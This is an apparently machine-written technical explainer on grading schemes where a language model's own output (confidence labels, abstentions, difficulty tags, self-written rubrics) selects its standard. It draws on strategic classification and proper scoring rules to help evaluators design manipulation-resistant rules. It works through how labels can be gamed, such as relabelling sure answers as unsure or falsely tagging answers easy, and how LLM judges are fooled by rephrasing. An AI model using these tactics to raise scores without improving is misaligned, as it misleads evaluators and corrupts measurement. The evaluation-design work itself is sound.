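# When a model's own outputs determine which standard it is graded against

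## What does it mean for a model's answer to choose its own standard?

A standard is self-selected when the answer being graded helps determine how strictly, or by what criteria, it is graded. Schools used such standards long before anyone tested a language model. In confidence-based marking, for instance, a student writes a confidence level next to each answer, and that level sets both the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. AI researchers have adopted that scheme and added others, some for testing models and some for training them. The worry with all of them is that a model might score better by steering towards an easier standard, without getting better at the task.

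A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a question has one right answer, the rule can be an answer key. For open-ended work, such as a report or a summary, the grader (often another language model) uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a score. Each criterion has a weight, the grader marks it as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. In training by reward, a program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The same rubric can be used for both testing and training, so a flaw in it can distort a measurement and also shape the model.

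The choice of standard can affect a grade much more than the choice of grading model. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had a language model grade reports on security flaws that the researchers had planted, so they knew which reports were correct. Under hand-written checks, 96 to 98% of the correct reports passed. Under checks that a model had generated for the same task, 2 to 8% passed, mostly because those checks demanded things the task did not require, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Swapping one grading model for another moved the results by a few points. The researchers decided which checks applied to each report in that experiment, but when a model's answer selects its own standard, the content of the answer helps determine which checks apply.

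### Notation

Let r be a response, meaning everything the grader reads: the answer, plus any confidence label or rubric that the model attached to it. For each standard k, write s_k(r) for the score that r would get under that standard. The assignment rule, a, takes a response and returns a standard, so k = a(r). The score that the model actually receives is then

S(r) = s_k(r), where k = a(r).

With a fixed standard, a(r) is the same whatever the model writes. Lin (2026) built such a system in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. A strong model reads the source documents once and extracts each question and its rubric, and cheaper models then grade every answer against that rubric. Across 3,456 grades, differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the graders for 0.2%. A model graded this way can raise its score only by writing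 an answer that does better under the fixed rubric.

With a self-selected standard, r enters the formula twice, once through its content and once through a(r). From here on, manipulation means changing the output to get a more favourable k without becoming better at the task. This definition excludes two related cases. If an evaluator uses a stricter rubric for medical questions than for small talk, the standard is not self-selected, because the question determines the rubric. Theel second case is a weakness in a fixed rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that an answer can fail on something essential and still make up the points on criteria that are easier to meet. That is a fault in s_k, which changing the assignment rule would not fix.

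### The forms it takes

- Stated confidence. In the confidence-based marking of *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes across 31 language models, a low-confidence answer earns 1 point if right and loses nothing if wrong. A high-confidence answer earns 3 or loses 6.
- Abstention. A reply of "I don't know" takes the question away from the answer key and earns a flat credit instead. Under one rule from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75.
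- Forecast groups. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain puts that day among the other 70% days, and the check is whether it rained on about 70% of them.
- Adaptive difficulty. An adaptive test chooses the next question from the answers so far, so early mistakes bring easier questions. Training has a relative of this. In the method of Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCtrl*, the model opens each response with the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]", and only responses with the easy tag can earn a bonus for brevity. *DeepCompress* (2025) does without the tag and labels a question simple or hard by how often the model's own sampled answers to it are right.
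- Self-written rubrics. In Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, the model writes a list of criteria and then an answer, and part of its reward depends on whether the answer meets those criteria.
- Comparison with the model's own other outputs. Many training methods sample a group of answers to one question and credit each answer by how far it stands above the group baseline, the group's average score. If 4 answers in a group of 16 are right, a right answer worth 1 point stands 0.75 above the average. If 15 are right, the same answer stands 0.06 above it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies comparison to the criteria themselves: a language model compares the trained model's response with one from a baseline model and writes new criteria from the differences.

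In some of these forms, no single response determines the standard. One answer in a group of sixteen contributes a sixteenth of its own baseline, and one rainy day barely changes how often it has rained on days with a 70% forecast. In these cases, r has to stand for the whole batch of outputs, and the interesting manipulations are changes to the batch.

### Sure and unsure

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and must label each answer "sure" or "unsure". The evaluator requires at least 90% of the sure answers to be right, and at least 50% of the unsure ones. The model is right 95% of the time on 60 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 40, and it can tell which are which.

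If the model labels its answers honestly, it easily meets the standard for sure answers but misses the one for unsure answers. It could instead move ten of the strong answers from "sure" to "unsure" and change nothing else.

| Labelling | "Sure" answers right | "Unsure" answers right | Bars cleared | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 57 of 60 (95%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 90% bar only | 73 |
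| Ten answers relabelled | 47.5 of 50 (95%) | 25.5 of 50 (51%) | both | 73 |

The model now passes, though its knowledge hasn't changed. This is possible because each standard applies to a group's average. Moving ten strong answers into the weak group raises that group's average, while the strong group's average stays the same because its remaining answers are just as good. Moving nine would have been enough (24.55 of 49, or 50.1%), but eight would not.

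These are expected values, and the results of a single run of 100 questions will vary by chance. If the questions are independent, the model clears the 50% bar about 13% of the time with honest labels and about 62% of the time with the altered ones. Moving more answers to "unsure" makes passing that bar even more likely. If the model labels every answer "unsure", it gets 73 of 100 right and no answers are held to the 90% bar. This makes the labels less useful to anyone who relies on them, because "unsure" used to mark answers that were right 40% of the time and now also covers ten that are almost certainly right.

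### Why self-selection is not a defect in itself

Letting a response influence its own standard can be acceptable. A scheme with several standards and a rule for assigning them can always be rewritten as a single scoring function S(r), which takes a response and returns a number like any other scoring rule. Describing the scheme in two steps therefore doesn't make it worse than one written in a single step.

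The abstention rule, for example, can be described in two steps, with one standard for attempts and another for abstentions. Kalai and colleagues write the score as a single formula, g + t × A, where g is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, A is 1 if the model abstains and 0 otherwise, and t is the credit for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from answering and t from abstaining, so it does best to answer exactly when p is greater than t. The evaluator lets the model choose its standard in order to get this behaviour.

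In *Certainty robustness* (2026), a model answers a question and then states a confidence x between 1 and 100. It gains x points if the answer is right and loses x if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is x(2p − 1), which increases with x whenever p is above one half. A model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 12 if it honestly states 60, and 20 if it states 100. *Certainty robustness* treats a positive average as a sign of good calibration, but a model that always states 100 and is right on 70% of the questions averages +40.

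Such a scheme is incentive compatible if the honest response has the highest expected combined score S. A response is honest if its label, abstention or rubric matches the model's best estimate of its own chances or of what the task requires.

A single weight can determine whether a model gains by choosing the wrong standard. In AdaCtrl, the reward includes 0.5 for a tag that matches the question's difficulty, which the training program measures by how often the model's sampled answers are right. A response tagged "[Easy]" can also earn up to 0.5 for brevity. Suppose two responses to a hard question are equally correct. The one tagged "[Hard]" earns 0.5 for matching, while a very short one falsely tagged "[Easy]" earns slightly less than 0.5, because only a response of zero length would earn the full brevity bonus. If the matching term had a weight of 0.3 instead, the short response with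 the false tag would earn more.

### Who does the optimising

A scoring rule that gives the wrong outputs the highest score does harm only when something pushes outputs towards that score. That push can come from training, from the model as it answers, or from the developer who decides what to submit.

Training can lead a model to choose its own standard without any intent. Suppose a developer used the sure/unsure test as a reward. In some batches, the model would happen to label a few strong answers "unsure". Those batches would pass more often, so each update would make that labelling more likely, even if the model didn't represent the two bars. *KnowRL* (2025) reports a similar drift when models were rewarded for consensus about tasks they had written themselves. Spot checks during training found tasks that were too simple or too complex, and the researchers added filters to remove them.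 *KnowRL* says the models come to "realise" which wording brings agreement, but selection by reward would produce the same drift without any such realisation.

To adjust its answer to the standard while answering, a model must have or infer the scoring rule, have a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and base its choice on both. It then makes sense to ask whether the choice was intentional, although a habit left over from training could produce the same output.

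The developer chooses the prompt, the confidence level at which an answer counts as "sure", and which version of the model to submit. Kalai and colleagues write that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and architecture. Someone who tries twenty prompts and submits the one that scores best may end up with the altered labels without ever looking at them.

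An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how the scoring rule can influence such decisions. They tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who follows the score would drop the safeguard under the first rule and adopt it under the second. The experiment does not show what any developer has done.

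### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

Anyone who has the scoring rule can work out the incentive it creates. Finding out whether a model acts on that incentive takes experiments, and the results so far are mixed.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would get 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence. The models still answered almost every question, even very hard ones. Their stated confidence contained information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer. When the researchers applied the correct cut-off to GPT-5-mini's own confidence figures, its average score at high penalties rose from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.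 The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points each of them scored below a model that always abstains.

These results are compatible with models having a working sense of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to change its confidence. The model abstained less often when its confidence was raised and more often when it was lowered. The likeliest explanation for all the results is that models use a confidence signal to decide whether to answer, but often don't set the cut-off at the level the scoring rule implies.

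Evaluators can also easily mistake a reaction to wording for a reaction to incentives. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models that were told to answer only above a stated probability. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though there was little room for it to rise. Without the line, there was plenty of room, and abstention fell by 5.5 points. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might mistake the effect of the added line for a response to the stakes.

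Wang and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues, and Moon used prompts that stated scoring rules favouring honest abstention, and many of the models failed to earn the available points. This makes it seem less likely that these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, deliberately game the standard as they answer, but it is little evidence about their successors. It also has no bearing on the other two routes, because a reward update, or a developer's choice between two versions, can exploit the sure/unsure bars even if the model never reacts to a scoring rule in its prompt.

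## When does it pay to aim for the easier standard?

The net benefit to a model of steering towards a more favourable standard depends on how much it gains from being graded against that standard and how much it gives up to appear to qualify. Computer scientists first analysed this trade-off for people applying for loans, jobs and school places, in a field called strategic classification.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so a program that predicts success at school would give weight to the number of books. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The count then stops predicting much, although no one has lied. The model that Hardt and colleagues built has three steps:

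1. The evaluator publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any set of features.
2. An agent with true features x sees the rule and presents features x', chosen to maximise f(x') − c(x, x'). Here c(x, x') is the cost of getting from x to x'.
3. The evaluator applies f to x', but wants a verdict that is right about x.

The evaluator moves first and has to stick to the published rule. It can therefore work out how agents would respond to each possible rule, and publish the one that does best after they have responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Benchmarks have the same order of moves when the organiser publishes the scoring and developers then prepare for it. (An evaluator who keeps refitting the rule to the latest responses faces a related problem, performative prediction, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey in *Dissecting Performative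 Prediction*.)

Acceptance raises the agent's payoff from −1 to +1, so an agent moves only if it can reach some accepted point at a cost below 2. The main result concerns "separable" costs. In the simplest case, every state has a value g, and moving costs the increase in g, or nothing if the new value is lower: c(x, x') = max{0, g(x') − g(x)}. A rejected agent that moves can then choose the accepted point with the lowest value. Only that value matters, however complicated the rule is, so the evaluator loses nothing by using a cutoff s and accepting whenever g(x') is at least s. The agents who end up accepted are those with g(x) > s − 2. An algorithm can try the possible cutoffs on labelled examples, allow for the shift of 2, and keep the best one. With enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as desired to the best that any rule could achieve against such agents.

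For general cost functions, however, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Separability is also a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it requires moving in at least one direction between any two states to have zero cost.

Ignoring how agents respond can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports that a spam classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered data, but only about 54% of the time once spammers could adapt (guessing would get 50%). Training the classifier to anticipate the adaptation brought accuracy back to about 80%. The experiment simulated the spammers' adaptation, however, so it doesn't show whether real agents optimise in this way.

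### The band below a tier boundary

Suppose a benchmark rates how well supported an answer looks, from 0 to 1. It grades answers rated 0.6 or above against a more lenient standard, which adds G = 0.2 to their expected score. A developer can raise the rating by padding answers with references, but the benchmark deducts points for length, so padding lowers the score by c = 2 per unit of increase in the rating.

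An answer that starts a distance d below the boundary loses c × d by crossing it and gains G. Crossing is worthwhile whenever d is less than G/c, which is 0.1 here. So every answer that starts above 0.5 crosses, and the lenient tier fills with answers the evaluator meant to keep out.

The evaluator can respond by raising the cutoff by the width of the band, to 0.7. Crossing is then worthwhile only for answers that start above 0.6, which restores the intended split. But answers between 0.6 and 0.7, which used to qualify as they stood, now have to be moved up to the cutoff. This reduces the net gain from the tier by 0.1 for an answer at 0.65, and by almost the tier's entire value for one just above 0.6.

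*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over an institution's ordinary, unadjusted cutoff raises this burden. It also shows, with US credit scores as an illustration, that the burden can fall hardest on groups that are already disadvantaged.

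Unequal costs are also a problem in the benchmark example, where raising the cutoff by 0.1, to 0.7, is the right correction only for a developer whose cost is 2 per unit. A developer whose cost is 4 has a band only 0.05 wide, so its answers between 0.6 and 0.65 miss a tier they deserve. A developer whose cost is 1 has a band 0.2 wide, so its answers still get in from 0.5 upwards.

Milli and colleagues assume that looking worse takes no effort. This assumption makes little difference to a lender, because nobody applies for a loan by trying to look less creditworthy. But self-selected standards often reserve the easier treatment for answers labelled "unsure" or for test-takers who seem weak. Under those standards, a model can benefit from looking worse, and if the assumption holds, it can do so without effort.

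### When a label costs nothing to change

Writing "unsure" instead of "sure" takes a model almost no effort. As c approaches zero, G/c grows without limit, the band covers the whole scale, and a model can reach any cutoff. The evaluator can then separate strong models from weak ones only through the payoffs, by making each tier unattractive to the models it isn't meant for.

Take an easier tier E and a harder tier H. Let p be a model's true probability of being right, or its ability, and let U_E(p) and U_H(p) be its expected scores in the two tiers. The gain from choosing the harder tier is

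D(p) = U_H(p) − U_E(p).

The single-crossing condition says that D rises strictly with p. Suppose the evaluator wants every model above some level t to choose H and every model below t to choose E, and can add a flat amount k, positive or negative, to all scores in H. The evaluator can achieve this for every choice of t if and only if single-crossing holds.

*Proof.* If D rises strictly, set k = −D(t). The gain from choosing H becomes D(p) − D(t), which is positive for every p above t and negative for every p below it. If D does not rise strictly, there are two levels p₁ < p₂ with D(p₁) ≥ D(p₂). Put t between them. Whatever k is, D(p₁) + k is at least as large as D(p₂) + k, so any k that draws the stronger model into H draws the weaker one in as well. ∎

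If k is wrong, strong and weak models may choose the same test even though D rises with ability. Suppose a weak model passes an easy test 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while a strong model passes them 95% and 70% of the time. If a pass counts as 1 on either test, choosing the hard test lowers the weak model's expected score by 0.50 and the strong model's by 0.25. D is higher for the strong model but negative for both, so both take the easy test.

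The evaluator could instead make a pass on the hard test worth v. The strong model then chooses the hard test if 0.70v > 0.95, or v is above about 1.36. The weak model avoids it if 0.10v < 0.60, or v is below 6. Any value between these limits separates the two models, so the evaluator has plenty of room for error in setting v.

A loophole can leave no value of v that leads the strong model to choose the hard test and the weak model to choose the easy one. If the weak model finds a trick that raises its pass rate on the hard test to 50%, it chooses the easy test only when v is below 1.2, which is too low to attract the strong model to the hard test. Deducting a fixed amount from the reward for each attempt at the hard test could still separate them. With v = 3 and a deduction of 1, choosing the hard test raises the strong model's average reward by 0.15 and lowers the weak model's by 0.10.

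A more basic fault of the sure/unsure test is that stronger answers improved the "unsure" group's average more, so the gain from honestly saying "sure" fell as p rose.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, design menus with fees of this kind. A regulator tests products for companies that privately know the probability q that their product doesn't work. Each contract on the menu has a threshold for approval, a reward R on approval and an upfront cost C. If the test approves an ineffective product with probability τ and an effective one with probability β, a company expects to earn

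R[qτ + (1 − q)β] − C.

This is a straight line in q, so two contracts with different slopes can cross only once. Shi and colleagues characterise all the menus that lead each company to pick the contract meant for it. With such a menu, the regulator does as well as if it knew every q, for an arbitrarily small extra expense. If the rewards are fixed in advance, it may be able to separate only some of the companies.

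The companies choose a contract but cannot tamper with the trial. A language model usually writes both the label and the answer, so it can also tailor the answer to the standard it has picked. Models also cannot always be ranked on a single scale of ability. *Searchable Menus* (2026) notes that single-crossing makes screening tractable in one dimension, but a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law may not have one value of p that fits the whole test.

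### Five conditions for manipulation

The arithmetic above gives a list of conditions. A self-selected standard invites manipulation when all five of these hold:

1. **The output controls the assignment.** If the question or an outside measurement picks the standard, rewriting the answer can't win a better one.
2. **Someone pools the scores, or treats them as equal.** A pass on the easy test and a pass on the hard test both counted as 1 in the example above. If the evaluator reports the tiers separately and readers don't add them up, there is no common currency in which to gain.
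3. **The gain exceeds the cost.** For a few words of text the natural cost is close to zero, but an evaluator can create one, as AdaCtrl does by withholding a bonus from responses with a false tag.
4. **Single-crossing fails, or the crossing falls in the wrong place.** The flat gain of 0.2 in the band example is a failure of this kind, because it is worth the same to everybody.
5. **Something optimises the score**, whether training, the model or its developer.

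The first four conditions are a matter of arithmetic. The fifth is where the theory fits AI least comfortably.

### Gaming or getting better

In Hardt and colleagues' model, every change is gaming, because moving from x to x' never alters what is true of the agent. Real agents can also improve. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, separates causal features from proxies. Opening extra credit lines may raise someone's credit score without making them any more likely to repay, whereas paying off debt improves both the score and the likelihood of repayment.

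A developer who wants answers to look better supported has the same choice. They can pad the answers with references or train the model to check its claims. If a unit of padding takes 2 units of effort and a unit of checking takes 5, a developer who cares only about the score will pad, and a higher cutoff will only lead to more padding. To get more checking, the evaluator has to make padding take more than 5 units of effort or measure something that padding doesn't change. This is demanding, because designing a rule that rewards only improvement amounts to working out which features cause the outcome, a result Podimata credits to earlier work by Miller and colleagues.

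*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who can either manipulate or improve. In its simulations, a firm that anticipated their choices could adjust its thresholds to satisfy fairness requirements and still preserve the incentive to improve. A firm that applied the same requirements without anticipating those choices could weaken that incentive for disadvantaged groups.

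An incentive can easily change how a language model words its answers without changing its ability. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was given the same mathematics problems with instructions that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5 to 16.7% of its answers when caution was praised and in 4.2% when confidence was. At medium reasoning effort, its accuracy was 62.5% under both instructions. At high effort, it was 79.2% with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for confidence, but with 24 runs in each condition, that is a difference of three answers. If hedged answers had been graded against an easier standard, praising caution would have moved more answers to that standard, with little sign that the model had become better at mathematics.

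### Do models respond as the theory assumes?

Strategic classification usually assumes that agents best-respond, meaning they choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Models often fail to do this when a prompt states the scoring rule, possibly because they don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon controlled for this by showing a model one of its own answers, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers, but the 12 small open models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. In the main experiment, some models also declined questions at a low threshold and then answered them at a higher one. For one model, no fixed set of beliefs could justify the pattern of responses on up to 40% of the questions.

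A larger commercial model did not do much better. *I-CALM* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on factual questions, with announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under those payoffs the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure, yet 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 lifts the required confidence to 99.4%, but the share of wrong answers stayed at 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 brought the share down to 28.5%. But when abstaining earns 40 and a right answer earns 1, the best response is never to answer, and the model still answered some questions. It seems to have responded to the larger reward without working out that it should always abstain.

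The theory has versions for agents like this. According to Podimata's survey, Jagadeesan and colleagues found that standard methods fail easily when agents don't respond exactly as assumed, and they proposed a model in which agents respond to a noisy version of the rule. An evaluator who relies on G/c may therefore badly misjudge how many answers cross a boundary when the only pressure is a rule in the prompt. G/c is a better guide to what training or a developer's search will eventually find.

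*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of the theory with language models. The study simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, such as hiring and loan applications. Each person had to decide how much effort to put into changing each of their features. In one version they followed the theoretical best response, and in the others they followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, none of which saw the decision rule. The table gives the average rise in people's scores.

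| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy for people who follow a model's advice. For averages in hiring, law school and public assistance that seems fair. (Where a model beats the "best response", it hasn't out-optimised it. The theoretical agent maximises score minus effort, and the model's advice may have cost more effort than it was worth.)

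Loan approval is the exception, and also where gaming worked best. The theoretical agent put most of its effort into taking out more real-estate loans, which raised the score but, by the design of the simulation, did nothing for the ability to repay. Its score rose by 0.095 and its real creditworthiness by 0.001. GPT-5 instead advised people to cut their debts and use less of their available credit, which hardly changed the score. When Xie and colleagues measured creditworthiness with a more complex model than the lender's own rule, GPT-5's advice improved it by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical agent.

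GPT-5 could not see the rule, so it could not know that real-estate loans were the weak spot. Sensible general advice was the best it could offer, and giving it is not evidence of restraint. A fairer test of gaming would show the model the rule and let it choose a standard for its own work, rather than advise someone else.

### Agreement with people is not resistance to gaming

The third condition, that the gain exceeds the cost, depends on how many points a cheap rewrite can buy. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, measured this for metrics that score a text by comparing it with a reference text. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and put each metric through three kinds of test:

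- Correlation with human ratings, on the four datasets that had suitable ratings.
- Degradation, in 37 tests. The researchers removed or corrupted information, for example by deleting every other sentence, and the score should fall.
- Manipulation, in 30 tests. They rephrased the text, added empty filler, or made its claims more extreme or more hedged, and the score should not rise.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
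|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Information metric, by token | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Information metric, whole text | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Information metric, by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

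Language models acting as judges agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate, and some of their errors were large. On a set of medical questions, one model wrote plausible answers from superficial context, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the full answers they replaced.

The metric in the last row splits the reference into single statements and uses a language model to check whether the candidate text supports each one. It then does the same with references from unrelated tasks and subtracts the second score from the first. A text that supports 8 of 10 statements in its own reference and 1 of 10 in an unrelated one scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If generic filler adds one supported statement to each side, the score is 0.9 − 0.2, which is still 0.7. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as a judge,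 so the protection against manipulation came from how the metric used the model.

This rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Rewriting a text without new knowledge of the reference cannot increase the information the text shares with the reference. The metric only estimates that information, but if its error is at most ε for every rewrite, such a rewrite can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. In terms of the band, the evaluator can't do much about c when the output is text, but it can push G towards zero for changes that add no information.

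The zeros in the last column need careful reading because a metric passes a manipulation test if its score shows no statistically significant rise. A metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30. The whole-text version is partly like that, since it resisted every manipulation but also missed 15 of the 37 degradations. The statement version is much more sensitive, but its robustness comes with weaker agreement with people. On summaries, its correlation with human ratings was 0.21, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5-mini.

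Xu and colleagues tested changes to the text under a standard that did not depend on the text. Still, an evaluator who uses a language model to sort answers into tiers is probably vulnerable to the same tricks, since a rephrasing that impresses a judge could also move an answer into a different tier. The manipulations in the study all came from a fixed list, whereas a developer or a training process would keep searching for new ones. Xu and colleagues recommend that future tests include an adversary that does the same.

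## When does a choice of confidence level draw out an honest report?

Whoever is being graded can freely change a confidence label, so an evaluator who wants honest labels has to choose marks that make each label worth using only for the answers it describes. The confidence-based marking in *Check The Scoreboard* does this. The physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin designed it for medical students at University College London and later called it certainty-based marking. In the version described in Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, the student declares a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 after each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks, and a wrong answer earns 0, −2 or −6, respectively.

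If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected marks are:

| Level | If right | If wrong | Expected mark | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 4/5 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 | above 4/5 |

The switch points are the probabilities at which two neighbouring levels give the same expected mark. They are 2/3, where p = 4p − 2, and 4/5, where 4p − 2 = 9p − 6. A student who is 75% sure expects 1 mark at level 2 and 0.75 at either of the other levels. Gardner-Medwin told students the two switch points, so they didn't have to work them out.

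### A smaller penalty removes the middle level

If an evaluator thought the −6 penalty at level 3 was too harsh and cut it to −3, level 2 would never be the best choice. The expected mark at level 3 would be 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, which is higher than the expected mark at level 2 whenever p is above 1/2. The expected mark at level 1 is higher than at level 2 whenever p is below 2/3. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

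Levels 1 and 3 now give the same expected mark at p = 0.6. A student who is 62% sure expects 0.62 marks at level 1, 0.48 at level 2 and 0.72 at level 3, so the student does best by claiming high confidence. Under the original marks, the same claim would have an expected mark of −0.42. The gain from claiming a higher level still rises with p, so the single-crossing condition holds, but level 3 overtakes level 1 before level 2 does. Level 2 is the best choice over some range only if the top penalty is more than 4.

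The evaluator could keep the −3 penalty and announce that level 3 means "more than 60% sure". The student who is 62% sure would then be honest in choosing level 3. Whether a scheme is incentive compatible depends on what the labels are supposed to mean, and the harm occurs when someone reads level 3 as "more than 80% sure".

The rule in *Certainty robustness* adds or subtracts the stated confidence. It has this fault more severely, because the lines for all its confidence levels cross at the same point. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, note that Ben-Simon and colleagues used a rule of this kind with students in 1997.

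### Every proper scoring rule is a menu of straight lines

Any tier that awards a for a right answer and b for a wrong one has an expected score of b + (a − b)p, which is a straight line in p. An answerer who wants the highest expected score picks whichever line is highest at their own p. Let G(p) be the score they expect from that choice. As p rises, the slope of the highest line never decreases, so G is a convex curve made of straight pieces.

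With more tiers, the pieces get shorter. If there is a tier for every probability from 0 to 1, G can be a smooth curve that each tier's line touches at one point. An evaluator can also work backwards. Choose any smooth convex curve G, and for each stated probability q use the line that touches the curve at q. The marks are then

- G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) for a right answer,
- G(q) − qG′(q) for a wrong one,

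where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. Someone whose true probability is p and who states q expects G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height of that line at p. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so no statement can do better than q = p.

The converse also holds. Under any rule that makes honest reporting optimal, the expected score for each possible report is a straight line in p, and the honest report's expected score is the highest of those lines at every p. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex, so every proper scoring rule is a menu of this kind.

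Statisticians call this the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (Kartik Waghmare and Johanna Ziegel, 2025), a review, credits the first general version to McCarthy in 1956 and the complete one to Gneiting and Raftery in 2007. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other. Certainty-based marking is proper but not strictly proper, since answerers who are 85% and 95% sure both do best by choosing level 3.

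The Brier score is a strictly proper rule. It subtracts the squared distance between the stated probability, q, and the outcome, so a right answer scores −(1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². Someone who is 70% sure and says so has an expected score of −0.21. If they say 90%, it falls to −0.25. The difference is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which they overstated their confidence.

### A model chooses its answer as well as its confidence

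Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot change the weather, a model that rates the correctness of its own answers can choose what it is forecasting. It can almost always produce an answer that is certainly wrong. If it gives that answer with zero confidence, its Brier score is 0, which is the maximum and the same score it would get for a right answer with full confidence. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success scores −0.25 on average.

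The rule is still proper, meaning that an honest confidence is best whatever answer the model gives. But the rule must also reward the model for giving its best answer, so G has to rise with p. The slope of G at any confidence level is the mark for being right minus the mark for being wrong, so a wrong answer must never earn more than a right one at the same level. Certainty-based marking meets this condition, since right answers earn 1, 4 and 9 marks more than wrong ones at its three levels. The Brier score fails it at every confidence below 50%. At a stated 20%, for instance, a wrong answer scores −0.04 and a right one −0.64.

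Adding a point for a correct answer fixes the Brier score, because the best expected score becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is harder to repair. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a right answer also earns an extra point, the best expected score is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

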